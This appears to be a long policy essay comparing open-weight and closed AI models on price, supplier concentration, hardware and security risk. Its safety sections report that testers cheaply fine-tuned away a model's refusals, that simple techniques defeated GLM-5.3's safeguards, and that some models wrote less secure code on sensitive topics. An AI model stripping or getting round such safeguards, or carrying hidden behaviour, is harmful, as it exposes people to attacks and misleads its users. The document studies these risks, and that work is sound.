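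By late October, closed models were often the better buy. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), by Village, a company that sells data tools, identified the most capable model available within each of 201 budgets for a single task. The budgets ranged from 1% to three times what the task would cost with GPT-5. An open-weight model won at 41% of the budgets in June and at 3% on 31 October. OpenAI's cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, won most of the budgets that open-weight models lost.

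The 3% depends partly on the range of budgets, since tiny open models still win at the lowest budgets. When Village widened the range to run from 0.3% to ten times GPT-5's cost, the open share rose to 16%. Village also used the prices of hosted services, and a company that keeps its own machines busy may pay less. Neither point explains the steep fall since June.

Open models may still be restraining prices despite the fall. If a closed company cuts its prices to stop customers switching to DeepSeek, the open model will look worse in Village's comparison because it had an effect. Village's history is consistent with this. Since 2024, each strong and cheap open release has won many of the budgets, and closed companies have then won back about half or more of them by the next quarter.

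But closed companies also compete with one another, and they can make cheap models themselves, for example by training a small model on the answers of their best one. Nobody knows what OpenAI would charge if DeepSeek did not exist. The price pressure from any single open model seems to fade within months, so customers need new releases to sustain it.

A company that releases weights also gives up some control over its own prices. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first such rise for an open model. Unlike OpenAI's customers, DeepSeek's could take the same weights to another host if one could run them for less.

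### Why closed models still take most of the money

Closed models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in November but took nearly three quarters of the spending. Taking that as 74% of spending and 27% of tokens, the average closed token cost almost eight times as much as the average open one:

(0.74 ÷ 0.27) ÷ (0.26 ÷ 0.73) ≈ 7.7

Some of this difference comes from the kinds of tokens people buy. Agents resend a lot of text that the host has already stored, which costs about an eighth as much as new input. Even so, many customers pay a high price for closed models when the same site offers cheaper open ones.

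Lambert (2026) argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that a task becomes far cheaper once a permissively licensed open model can do it, but that open models stay behind because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Lambert has spent years building open models and still pays for closed ones.

Science is one area where this seems to be happening. 凤凰网科技 reports that on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the other open models scored below 10%. V4.1 Flash is a low-priced model, so this comparison may overstate the gap between the best open and closed models. Still, a customer who needs this work done can't use the open models' low prices to negotiate a better deal.

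In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects open models to take over repetitive work, such as sorting customers' messages, where a company can test one task thoroughly and then leave the model running. He expects closed models to keep the users who keep bringing new problems. Those users also help developers improve the models, because developers can use tools such as Claude Code to see which real tasks a model fails at and train on them.

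Investors worry more about the closed companies than Lambert does. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that open models will turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for Anthropic's and OpenAI's profit margins. They think this fear is too pessimistic. Anthropic's annual revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since May 2025, even though open models improved quickly in that time.

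Open models' share of spending may still rise. On Vercel's service, it rose from under 4% to nearly 9% in July 2026. For now, the evidence fits the earlier invented example, in which open models protect customers with easy tasks and closed companies earn most of their money from those with difficult ones.

### Who holds power among open models?

If a few companies also controlled the supply of open models, customers would only trade one kind of dependence for another. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, using Hugging Face's complete record of downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, which covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to records outsiders cannot see.

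Raw download counts are misleading because software often downloads models automatically. One widely used program fetches a small, obsolete Meta model every time its developers test their code. The researchers therefore counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many results, they also counted only downloads of models less than a year old. They considered OpenRouter's figures instead, but found its range of models and users too narrow.

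To measure concentration, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists calculate by squaring each supplier's share of a market and adding the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 1, and a market split equally among ten suppliers scores 0.1. Squaring gives the largest suppliers most of the weight.

Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022, but their share then fell sharply. The share of companies as a whole fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while that of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. Groups that Hugging Face classes as communities, often volunteers who work together online, had almost 10%.

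The study lists the leading developers of models that were less than a year old in August 2025. The top ten developers' shares give a concentration index of about 0.05, roughly what twenty equal developers would produce. If three providers hold 88% of US enterprises' online use, the index for that market must be at least 0.26, slightly higher than four equal sellers would produce. By this measure, power over open models is spread much more widely than power over closed ones.

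But most of the individuals and communities do not build models from scratch. The developer with the most downloads, at 16%, was a community account run for LM Studio, a program for using models on a personal computer. The account mainly repackages other developers' models in formats that run well on those machines. Three groups like this together had more than 22% of downloads. Much of the earlier growth came from people who trained Stable Diffusion, an image model, to imitate particular artistic styles. People who repackage or adapt models influence how others use AI, but they still depend on someone else for the base model.

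Concentration began to rise again in 2025, as downloads shifted to a few Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had 14% of downloads of recent models, and China's total of 17.1% passed the United States' 15.8% for the first time. Downloads of a repackaged copy of Qwen are counted under whoever repackaged it, so these figures understate how many people use Alibaba's work. The House committees later put Chinese models at 41% of downloads over the year before their report, though they may have counted differently. Developers have made more than 170,000 models from Qwen, according to 凤凰网科技.

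Companies' models also meet some of the research needs that supporters want community projects to meet. 凤凰网科技 reports that at the latest editions of three major AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. But researchers increasingly lack access to the data used to train open-weight models. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data accounted for 79% of downloads up to 2022 and less than 40% in 2025. Fully open community projects publish their training data, an advantage they would keep even if Alibaba or Moonshot released better models.

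### What could stop the supply?

A company that publishes one model's weights can decide not to publish the next model's. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it described as a rival to the leading American models, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Airbnb's existing Qwen models will keep working. But Alibaba can give away good models to attract developers and keep its best one for paying customers, which is roughly what the closed companies do with their cheap and expensive models.

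A company can also tighten its licence terms. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It also mentions reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Stanford researchers quoted by The Decoder warn that Beijing's continued support for open-weight development is "by no means guaranteed".

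Companies may run out of money to build open models. According to the committee, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which state investment funds and subsidised computing help to cover. The researchers at Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, are unsure whether these companies' business strategies can last. In Interconnects, Lambert writes that economics alone determines the supply of open models, however many people want them. He expected Chinese developers to start struggling to raise money as early as late 2026, and the effects to appear in their models three to nine months later.

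The US government could slow the releases too. Chinese companies have been able to use Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. If Moonshot lost this access entirely, it would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

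Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier when Moonshot released its weights. If Moonshot released a major model every six months, each two months behind at release, the lag would grow from two months to eight before the next release. Users of its newest model would be about five months behind on average. With a year between releases, the lag would average about eight months and reach fourteen. In practice, other developers would fill some of the gaps.

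Chinese developers may also depend on the closed American models that their own models compete with. US security agencies believe that six leading Chinese developers collected answers from American models on an industrial scale to train their own, a practice called distillation. The House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation, so an effective ban would slow open models down. Lambert agrees that distillation helps but doubts that restricting it would decide how far behind open models are. Reinforcement learning, which relies on a model's own attempts at tasks, now matters more.

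None of these threats affects the weights that people have already downloaded. American companies have also started releasing open weights again, so users would still get new models if the Chinese developers stopped. Meta, Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Reflection all released notable models in autumn 2026. Village found that America's best new open models typically reach a given level about three months after a Chinese model does, and Amazon Ergo was roughly that far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

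American companies are not a guaranteed source either. Lambert points out that the leading open model was almost always one of Meta's Llamas until about a year before he wrote, and then all the leading ones came from China. Users got through that change because new suppliers appeared in time. Amazon and Nvidia do have a lasting commercial reason to release models, because they sell computing.

Community projects would be a slow replacement if all of these companies stopped releasing models. Closed models first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level in early September 2026. If community-built models stay about 22 months behind closed ones, as Marin's Snowball was, one would reach that level in mid-2028. Until then, users would have nothing better than the models they had already downloaded. Marin's much larger 535-billion-parameter model may shorten the wait, but the community would also lose the datasets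 that companies such as Nvidia now provide.

### Building on someone else's base model

Many builders are short of computers, so they start from a company's model. Prime Intellect, the start-up behind two earlier training runs over the internet, built INTELLECT-3 this way. It did its own post-training on GLM-4.5-Air, whose base version Z.ai had pretrained and published. The resulting model has 106 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active for each token. Prime Intellect published its training software and many of its practice tasks along with the weights.

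This gave Prime Intellect control over post-training, the stage that probably accounts for most of the gap between community models and the leading ones. The company chose the tasks, wrote the graders and decided what counted as a good answer. Others can repeat that work, change it or apply it to a different base model. Post-training can also cheaply undo some of the original developer's choices. According to Bot Mutiny, testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model on dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is also why such models worry governments.

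Z.ai made other choices that the borrower can't change. The base model's size and structure determine how much memory it needs and much of what it costs to run. A borrower can add knowledge by training the model further on new text, but it can't remove particular documents from the pretraining, and without the data it can't check which documents Z.ai used. If the model is weak in Swahili or reproduces a copyrighted book, the borrower can reduce the problem but may never find its cause.

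Hidden behaviour is the most troubling case. The House committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A builder would notice this only by including such topics in test requests for code, which few people would think to do. The behaviour could be planted, or it could be an accidental effect of training a model to avoid certain subjects, and outsiders have trouble telling which without the developer's data and records.

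Users may not know whose model they are using. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. The public found out only after an independent developer identified the base model. Prime Intellect said openly that its base model came from Z.ai, so anyone worried about Z.ai's training could at least take that into account.

A team that builds on a borrowed base model also has to wait for the next one. When a better model comes out, the team can reuse its tasks and software but must run the post-training again. If none does, the team can keep improving the old model for a while, but that model's pretraining will limit how far it can get. Prime Intellect and Anysphere are fairly independent of closed companies, but they still need somebody to publish a good base model every year or so.

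### Who can run the result?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. Storing each one as a 4-bit number, which allows only 16 different values, takes half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

All of the weights have to be in fast memory. Although a mixture of experts uses only some of its weights for each token, the next token may need different ones, and fetching them from a disk would be very slow. The model needs more memory for the text it is working on. The table gives the memory needed for the weights alone, at 4 bits each, and the number of 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chips that would hold them.

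| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | 1 |
| Marin Snowball | 67 billion | 34 GB | 1 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 106 billion | 53 GB | 1 |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 268 GB | 4 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Rounding to 4 bits can make a model worse if its developers did not train it for that, so some of these models may need more memory in practice.

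The best consumer graphics cards have 32 gigabytes of memory. One card is enough to run Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026 and which gained users' approval on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model. Kimi K3 would need 44 of them. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips could hold Kimi K3's weights, with little room for anything else. Renting such a server costs about $36,000 a month, and a busy service would probably need two servers.

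At GLM-5.3's average cost of $3.99 per software task, $36,000 would pay a hosting service for about 9,000 tasks, or 300 a day for a month. Kimi K3 may cost more per task, but small organisations would rarely have enough work to justify their own server. Most people who download models choose much smaller ones. Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of models downloaded in 2025 was 20.8 billion parameters, but the median was only 406 million, because a small number of users with powerful machines pulled the mean up.

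Developers complain more about the difficulty of running open models than about their quality. In a survey for Mozilla, 27% named high computing costs as a challenge and 23% named complex deployment, while 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools. If that is right, a community could help a lot by making existing models easier to run, without pretraining new ones.

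Hosting services solve the hardware problem for most customers, and competition among them partly answers the earlier objection that openness leaves power with the owners of computers. The number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year, and no single host can charge much more than the others for the same weights. However, access to the hosts is becoming more centralised. Since November 2026, Hugging Face has sent its users' requests to language models through OpenRouter (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*). Mozilla reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter.

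A hosted copy is also less dependable than one on the user's own machines, because a government can order every host in its territory to drop a model. The House committees have already proposed barring Chinese models from federal systems and from some uses in critical infrastructure. Keeping a spare copy costs very little, because 1.4 terabytes fits on an ordinary hard drive, but to use it in an emergency, the owner would still have to find somebody willing to rent them a server.

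## Would a community model that caught up create dangers of its own?

Yes, and they would come from the same features that make it useful. Nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded, which protects criminals as well as customers whom a company wants to cut off. Companies with closed models can watch how people use them and block those who misuse them. A community gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

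Community-built models are still too weak to offer attackers much they don't already have, but the best open-weight models from companies show the risks a community project would have to manage if it caught up.

### What attackers can do with an open model

A published security fix reveals something about the flaw it repairs, and users stay exposed until the update reaches them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of whether Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could take advantage of that delay. The model produced working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

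The $1,000 figure applies only to a team that has already done the preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, and about the same on Google's Chrome, where the attacks failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla has since fixed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. But such attacks used to require an expert with plenty of time, or special access to a closed model, and no provider's safeguards hindered the researchers.

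Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of those safeguards in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They report that simple techniques defeated the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their protections on. Anthropic sells Claude, so the comparison deserves some suspicion, but Epoch AI's experience supports the part about GLM-5.3.

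### How much danger does one more model add?

Researchers debated this before any open model could do such things. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and colleagues argued that some future models might be so dangerous that developers should not publish their weights. They suggested getting many of the benefits of open release in other ways, such as giving selected researchers and auditors access.

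Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that analysts should count only the marginal risk of an open model, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models and older tools. Analysts would first assess how serious a threat is without open models and how well existing defences cope with it, then show what open models change and how hard that change would be to defend against. They found that the research at the time was mostly insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

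The evidence is now stronger for hacking. Anthropic had already reported that its closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, but it let only selected organisations use that model. GLM-5.3 gave a comparable ability to anyone who could rent the chips, which is the kind of added risk that Kapoor and colleagues asked people to demonstrate.

Their method also supports a good defence of community projects. GLM-5.3's weights are now permanently available, so another open model with the same abilities adds very little danger. A community model would add much danger only if it were better at something harmful than every open model before it. It could push down a company's prices only under the same condition, so a project that trails Z.ai and Moonshot by a year has little effect on either danger or prices.

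Seger and colleagues' remedy has become harder to apply. Withholding a model works only if nobody else releases one as good, and several Chinese and American companies now publish the weights of strong models. Selected access also can't replace having a copy, because a company or a government can end it, as happened with Fable 5.

It is much less certain whether criminals are using these models to do serious damage. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does, but only a little, because a month is a short time and someone who runs a model on their own machines leaves no record with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

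### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little once the weights are public, because others can train the refusals away using little compute. A safeguard has to be harder to remove than this to keep working after release.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning the dangerous material by filtering its training data. The team, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, used knowledge related to biological weapons as its example. The filter has two stages. A fast search flags any document that contains at least two terms from a specialist list, and lets the other 92% through. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selects which flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

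The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. To be safe, it skipped the second stage of filtering for most of the text and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the total. Only one version used the more careful two-stage filter, for the last 50 billion tokens, which removed about 5% of documents there instead of 9.4%.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model can beat chance without knowing the biology. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than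 chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the unwanted subjects, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps, and the filtered models resisted the attack better than the alternatives in all but one of the comparisons. This is impressive, but the attack took only 17 hours on two chips and used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. A well-funded group could train for much longer.

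A filtered model can also use material it is given, such as a paper found by a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a second safeguard that scrambles how the model processes harmful topics. None of their defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents. They point out that a person who can find the paper could also read it without the model. That is reassuring for a model of this size, but less so for one strong enough to explain the paper and help plan the work.

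Fully open projects have an advantage here. EleutherAI published its filtering code, data and models, so outsiders can check what the team removed and how well the removal worked. The same material would help someone identify the missing text, although retraining the model from scratch with that text would cost as much as the original run.

### What Moonshot's cut achieved

Moonshot has tried to remove hacking ability from a model more than 400 times as large. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

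Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they took away only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3:

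(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

More attempts could make up much of what was lost. Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model managed it within three attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the released model would solve about 94% of them within five attempts, more than the uncut model solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may never solve some of them, so the true gain would be smaller.

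Outside tests suggest the model is still formidable. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government testing bodies, put Kimi K3 well below the leading models. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the new model matched Anthropic's restricted model from June on three simulated company networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi refused none of the tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful simulated attack cost about $42.

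Data filtering probably works better on facts than on skills. A model can't recall a fact about a virus that wasn't in its training data, and O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested recall. Attacking software requires reading code, using tools and recovering from failed attempts. Programmers pay for these same abilities, so a developer can't remove them all and still have a good coding model.

Moonshot also made its new data cuts after pretraining. Its Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts could not remove anything K3 had already learned. A community project that filtered its data from the start of pretraining might achieve more, but Moonshot's figures don't show how much more.

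The figures do show that a model's marginal risk depends heavily on which model it is compared with. Without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test. With them, it scored slightly lower, so its release added nothing beyond what DeepSeek's model could already do. But it scored 48 points higher than Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released only three months earlier. Every developer in such a sequence can truthfully say that its own model changed little, even while the ability available to everyone rises quickly. AISI's tests suggest that Kimi may have added more than Moonshot's figures imply, because no open-weight model had reached that level on AISI's networks before.

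### Rules that depend on large data centres

Governments can't recall a model's weights once they are released, so they might try to control the training of dangerous models instead. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI assume that strong models are trained in a few very large data centres, or in groups of them joined by dedicated cables, which officials can easily track. If people can train models over the internet instead, regulators who rely on watching data centres will miss every model small enough to train that way.

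Community models are weak for now. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of that. But a volunteer network as fast as Folding@home at its peak would pass the threshold in about seven weeks without a large data centre, if it could use all its speed for training.

Officials would still have ways to find such a run. A project that wants strangers to join has to advertise, so hiding from regulators would also mean hiding from most of the people whose computers it needed. Covenant AI is a company that kept everyone's updates with one commercial storage provider, and a regulator could write to either company.

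Post-training leaves a bigger gap in these rules. Moonshot took a model whose hacking ability was well below the frontier and brought it level with Mythos 5 without pretraining it again. It had already published the weights it started from, so another group with enough chips and suitable tasks could have tried the same thing. Much of that work is generating attempts at tasks, which is the easiest part of training to spread over the internet. Inspectors who looked only for huge pretraining runs would miss it, and a safety test on release day can't show what others will later train the model to do.

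Governments can also restrict releases directly. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that in October China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and limits on exporting AI-assisted tools for finding flaws. If officials treated open-weight general coding models as such tools, community projects could lose some of the base models they build on.

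### What slowing the frontier would mean for community projects

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

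A law aimed at the frontier would probably not apply to today's community projects, but it would apply to one that caught up. A project like Marin could meet some of the duties more easily than Anthropic, because it already publishes its data, code and training records. Other duties would be a heavy burden on a staff of ten, and a decentralised training run has no laboratory where an evaluator could work.

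A 2024 essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, warned that licensing AI developers could concentrate the work in the largest companies. It suggested using open projects' documentation practices as a model for regulation, which is still sensible advice. The essay also called most fears about AI "uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated", but that is harder to maintain about hacking after the tests of 2026.

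The waiting period would not do much to help community projects catch up. Suppose companies produce a much stronger model every six months, and the rule adds two and a half months each time. The frontier's recent rise of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index would slow to about 10:

14 × 6 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 9.9

A project that started 22 months (about 26 points) behind and kept gaining 14 points a year would still need more than six years to close the gap. The real effect could be smaller, since companies could keep working with their older models during the wait. Community projects also learn from what the leaders do, so a slower frontier would probably slow them too.

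### Would a deliberate lag help?

A community project could instead stay a few months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, so that defenders have time to use those models first. AISI says the gap between closed and open models already gives "advance notice" of what will soon be available without the protections that companies put on closed models.

The head start has been useful at least once. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that a single Firefox release in April fixed 271 flaws found this way (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the results partly to more capable models and partly to Mozilla's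 better methods of directing them, so early access alone would have achieved less. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared. In tests that Blanco cites, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

Chinese developers already accept short delays. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to find faults in a model's safeguards, but hardly enough to fix vulnerable software around the world. Moonshot aims not to advance the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability with its open weights, and says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's results are consistent with such a delay, since Kimi performed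 level with a model that was about five months old when Kimi's weights came out.

Such a lag would matter little for routine work. It would harm people in direct competition with the users of better models, including defenders whom Anthropic and OpenAI don't select for early access. Moonshot argues that open weights let many more organisations check their own software, including old programs that get little attention. A lag would make those organisations wait. It would also leave the leading companies as the only ones with the strongest systems for a few months at a time, so it wouldn't ease the worry that a small group could seize power.

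Some of these harms would be smaller if the leading companies gave early access to far more defenders, such as the maintainers of small open-source programs, but community projects can't make the companies do this.

A deliberate lag would also be easier for some projects than for others. A team that trains on one cluster can publish its data and code and hold back the weights for a while, but it would have to hold back the copies saved during training too, which researchers like to study. Covenant-72B's participants each held the entire model from the start, so nobody could have delayed its release. Pluralis's method, which gives each machine only a few layers, would allow a delay, but it would also allow the model to stay closed for good.

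The lag, however long, helps only to the extent that fixes reach users. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thinks that AI can now find and fix flaws quickly enough and that deploying the fixes is the remaining difficulty. Epoch AI's experiment supports this. Finding more flaws means publishing more fixes, and attackers can use each one to see where to look until users have the update. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for months after a fix, but the published code was enough for GLM-5.3. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues want software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster.
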